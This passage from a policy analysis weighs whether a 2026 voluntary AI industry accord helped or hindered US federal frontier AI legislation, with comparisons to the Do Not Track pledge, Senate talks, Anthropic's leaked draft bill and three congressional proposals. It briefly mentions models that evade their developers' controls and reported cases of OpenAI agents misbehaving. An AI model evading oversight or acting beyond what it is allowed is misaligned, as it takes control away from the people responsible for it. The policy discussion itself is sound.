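A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, tried to settle both questions. The advertising alliance left the group in September 2013. Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014, and the group closed in January 2019 without a standard that the industry would follow.

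No federal law followed, although Senator Jay Rockefeller proposed a Do Not Track bill in 2011 and again in 2013, and the Obama administration published a draft privacy bill in 2015.

The pledge may have held off a law in the months after February 2012, but it was probably not the main obstacle. If it had been, its collapse in 2013 should have made a law more likely, yet the idea still made no progress. Republicans controlled the House throughout, and Congress has not passed a general privacy law since. Because of the pledge, privacy campaigners probably lost about a year and a half of high public interest rather than a law that was about to pass. In Glachant's model of unenforceable agreements, a company keeps its word because breaking it brings back the threat of a law, but that threat did not return when the advertisers abandoned this pledge.

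Congress had not acted, but since 2020 California's rules have required many businesses to treat a similar browser signal as a legal demand to stop selling the user's data. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle a case that included its failure to respond to the signal. The state's rules also specify what a company must do when it receives the signal, which was never settled under the 2012 promise.

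### The Senate before the accord

The 2026 accord mentions legislation only once, in a sentence quoted by Roll Call, which says that codification may make sense "over time". That sentence gives no date or condition and commits nobody to support a bill, so a signatory could lobby against every AI bill in Congress without contradicting it. Some Republicans still treated the day's meeting as a first step. Senator Thom Tillis told reporters that it was "more a matter of getting the process started", and that the industry could work out which self-imposed rules it could operate under.

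Congress was already struggling to pass anything. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models.

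The optimism lasted less than a week. By 16 September the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026). Saxena found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

The bipartisan talks had stopped by the morning of the signing. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had been negotiating with Klobuchar, the Democrat with whom he had written the TAKE IT DOWN Act. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published hours before the White House lunch, quoted Cruz as saying "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

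### The objection on the day of signing

Later that day, 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent. This procedure lets a bill pass without a recorded vote, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. Roll Call reports that Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to:

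- give the board access to a new frontier model at least 45 days before release;
- put safety plans in place;
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily or without both parties.

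The objection came before the White House published the accord, and none of the reasons Roll Call reports for it depend on the accord. Cruz had made similar arguments about state laws and China for two years. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that a Republican bill, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, had also failed to get unanimous consent in mid-September. One senator's objection is enough to block such a request, so these failures show little about how a full vote would have gone.

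Even before the accord appeared, senators who expected the White House to act may have felt less need to compromise, though nobody involved has said so publicly. The accord also did not satisfy everyone in Trump's party. On the same day, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called in the Washington Post for mandatory testing before release. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

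### Anthropic's draft

Two weeks after the signing, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, one of the signatories, had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's SB 53 ($1 billion in damage, or 50 people killed or seriously injured). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

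Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each lab and its frontier models. The labs could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours after the assessment ended. If the evaluator found the risk in the first week of a ten-week assessment, the report could therefore come more than two months later.

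The draft was stricter than the accord in some respects, because evaluators would report dangers to the government and not only to a board committee. But it was weaker than the main bill already before the House, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Hashim argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it was without any new law, and that passing it could "slam" the policy window "shut". If that is right, a weak statute can hold off a strong one as well as any pledge can, and perhaps for longer, because Congress can take years to return to a subject after passing a law on it.

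Anthropic defended the draft by saying that it turned proposals the company had been making since June into a bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see the ideas in that form. He added that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing (deliberately slowing development) were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company may circulate a bill that falls short of its ideal, but he thought that offering these terms as a starting point was still "a very bad sign".

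The draft would also have overridden some state laws. After a backlash from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

### The three federal proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

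| Proposal | Who tests the models | Control over release | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger ones in force |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release | Leaves stronger ones in force |
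| SAFE AI Act (Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards; the commerce secretary can block them | Leaves stronger ones in force |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Independent evaluators, whom the labs may pay | Government can block only for an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some |

The FRONTIER Act predates the accord. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the cosponsors. Its provisions came from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks among the bill's requirements, with duties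 that varied by developer size. The bill also aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards.

Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November without Obernolte as a formal partner, though she says the two are still talking. The accord could be part of the reason, if Obernolte now thinks a law is less urgent. A simpler explanation is that the new version drops the uniform national standard, which was one of the original bill's main attractions for Republicans.

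Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, had been arguing for a law since before the accord, and introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), published on 13 September, Schiff welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and said only legislation could make every company accept them. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already treats the most powerful models.

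Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let CAISI, the federal testing body, require a set level of human oversight and limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. CAISI could use those powers to forbid fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without human direction.

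The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the act's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in July 2027, they would take effect in January 2029, when a new president takes office. By then AI models could be several generations ahead of those that prompted the bill.

The bill's sponsors argued that it was needed because promises like the accord's were not enough. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself" and that safety should never depend "on a company's promise". Maloy, a Republican from Utah, wants "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. The accord also promises outside auditors, so Maloy's support for the bill suggests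 that at least one Republican did not think a voluntary version was enough.

### How to tell whether the accord matters

Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. That gives observers a fresh starting point. The following signs would be more informative than whether a law eventually passes:

| What to watch | Sign that the accord delayed a law | Sign that it advanced one |
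|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers' reasons | A committee chair postpones a vote to see how the companies' audits turn out | Sponsors cite the audits to show that a legal duty is workable |
| The wording of bills | Signatories press for terms weaker than those they signed | A bill adopts a detail that came from the accord, such as reports to an independent board committee |
| Signatories' conduct | They oppose a law requiring what they have already promised | They ask Congress to extend their promises to Microsoft and Amazon |
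| Audit findings | The findings stay with company boards | Congress obtains them and uses them to write the law |

An audit requirement in a later law would not by itself show that the accord led to that law, because the FRONTIER Act contained one two months before the accord. The TAKE IT DOWN Act could be wrongly credited to a pledge in the same way, since it became law after the pledge but was introduced as a bill before it.

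Companies' lobbying will be hard to follow because federal law requires them to report each quarter which bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took. Reports for the last quarter of 2026 are due in January. The public learned what Anthropic was asking for in October only because somebody gave the draft to a reporter.

Audit findings could have the largest effect, although the accord sends them only to board committees. Congressional committees can subpoena documents, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats take over Congress in January. If an auditor found that half of a developer's controls did not work, a committee could use the report, which might not exist without the accord, to argue for a law. A company that foresees this may ask its auditor to put less in writing.

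Other events will make any effect of the accord hard to isolate. Since the signing, voters have elected a new Congress, OpenAI has disclosed more cases of its agents misbehaving, and California has sued the company. Any of these could explain why the December proposals are stricter than July's. If no law is enacted in 2027, the cause will be just as unclear, since Trump could veto a bill and Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI before the accord either.

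It would be fairer to compare bills on different subjects. The accord covers audits and internal controls but not, for example, who is liable when an AI agent harms a stranger. If bills on audits slowed in 2027 while bills on liability kept moving, the accord would be a plausible cause. If both kinds moved at the same pace, the accord probably made little difference.
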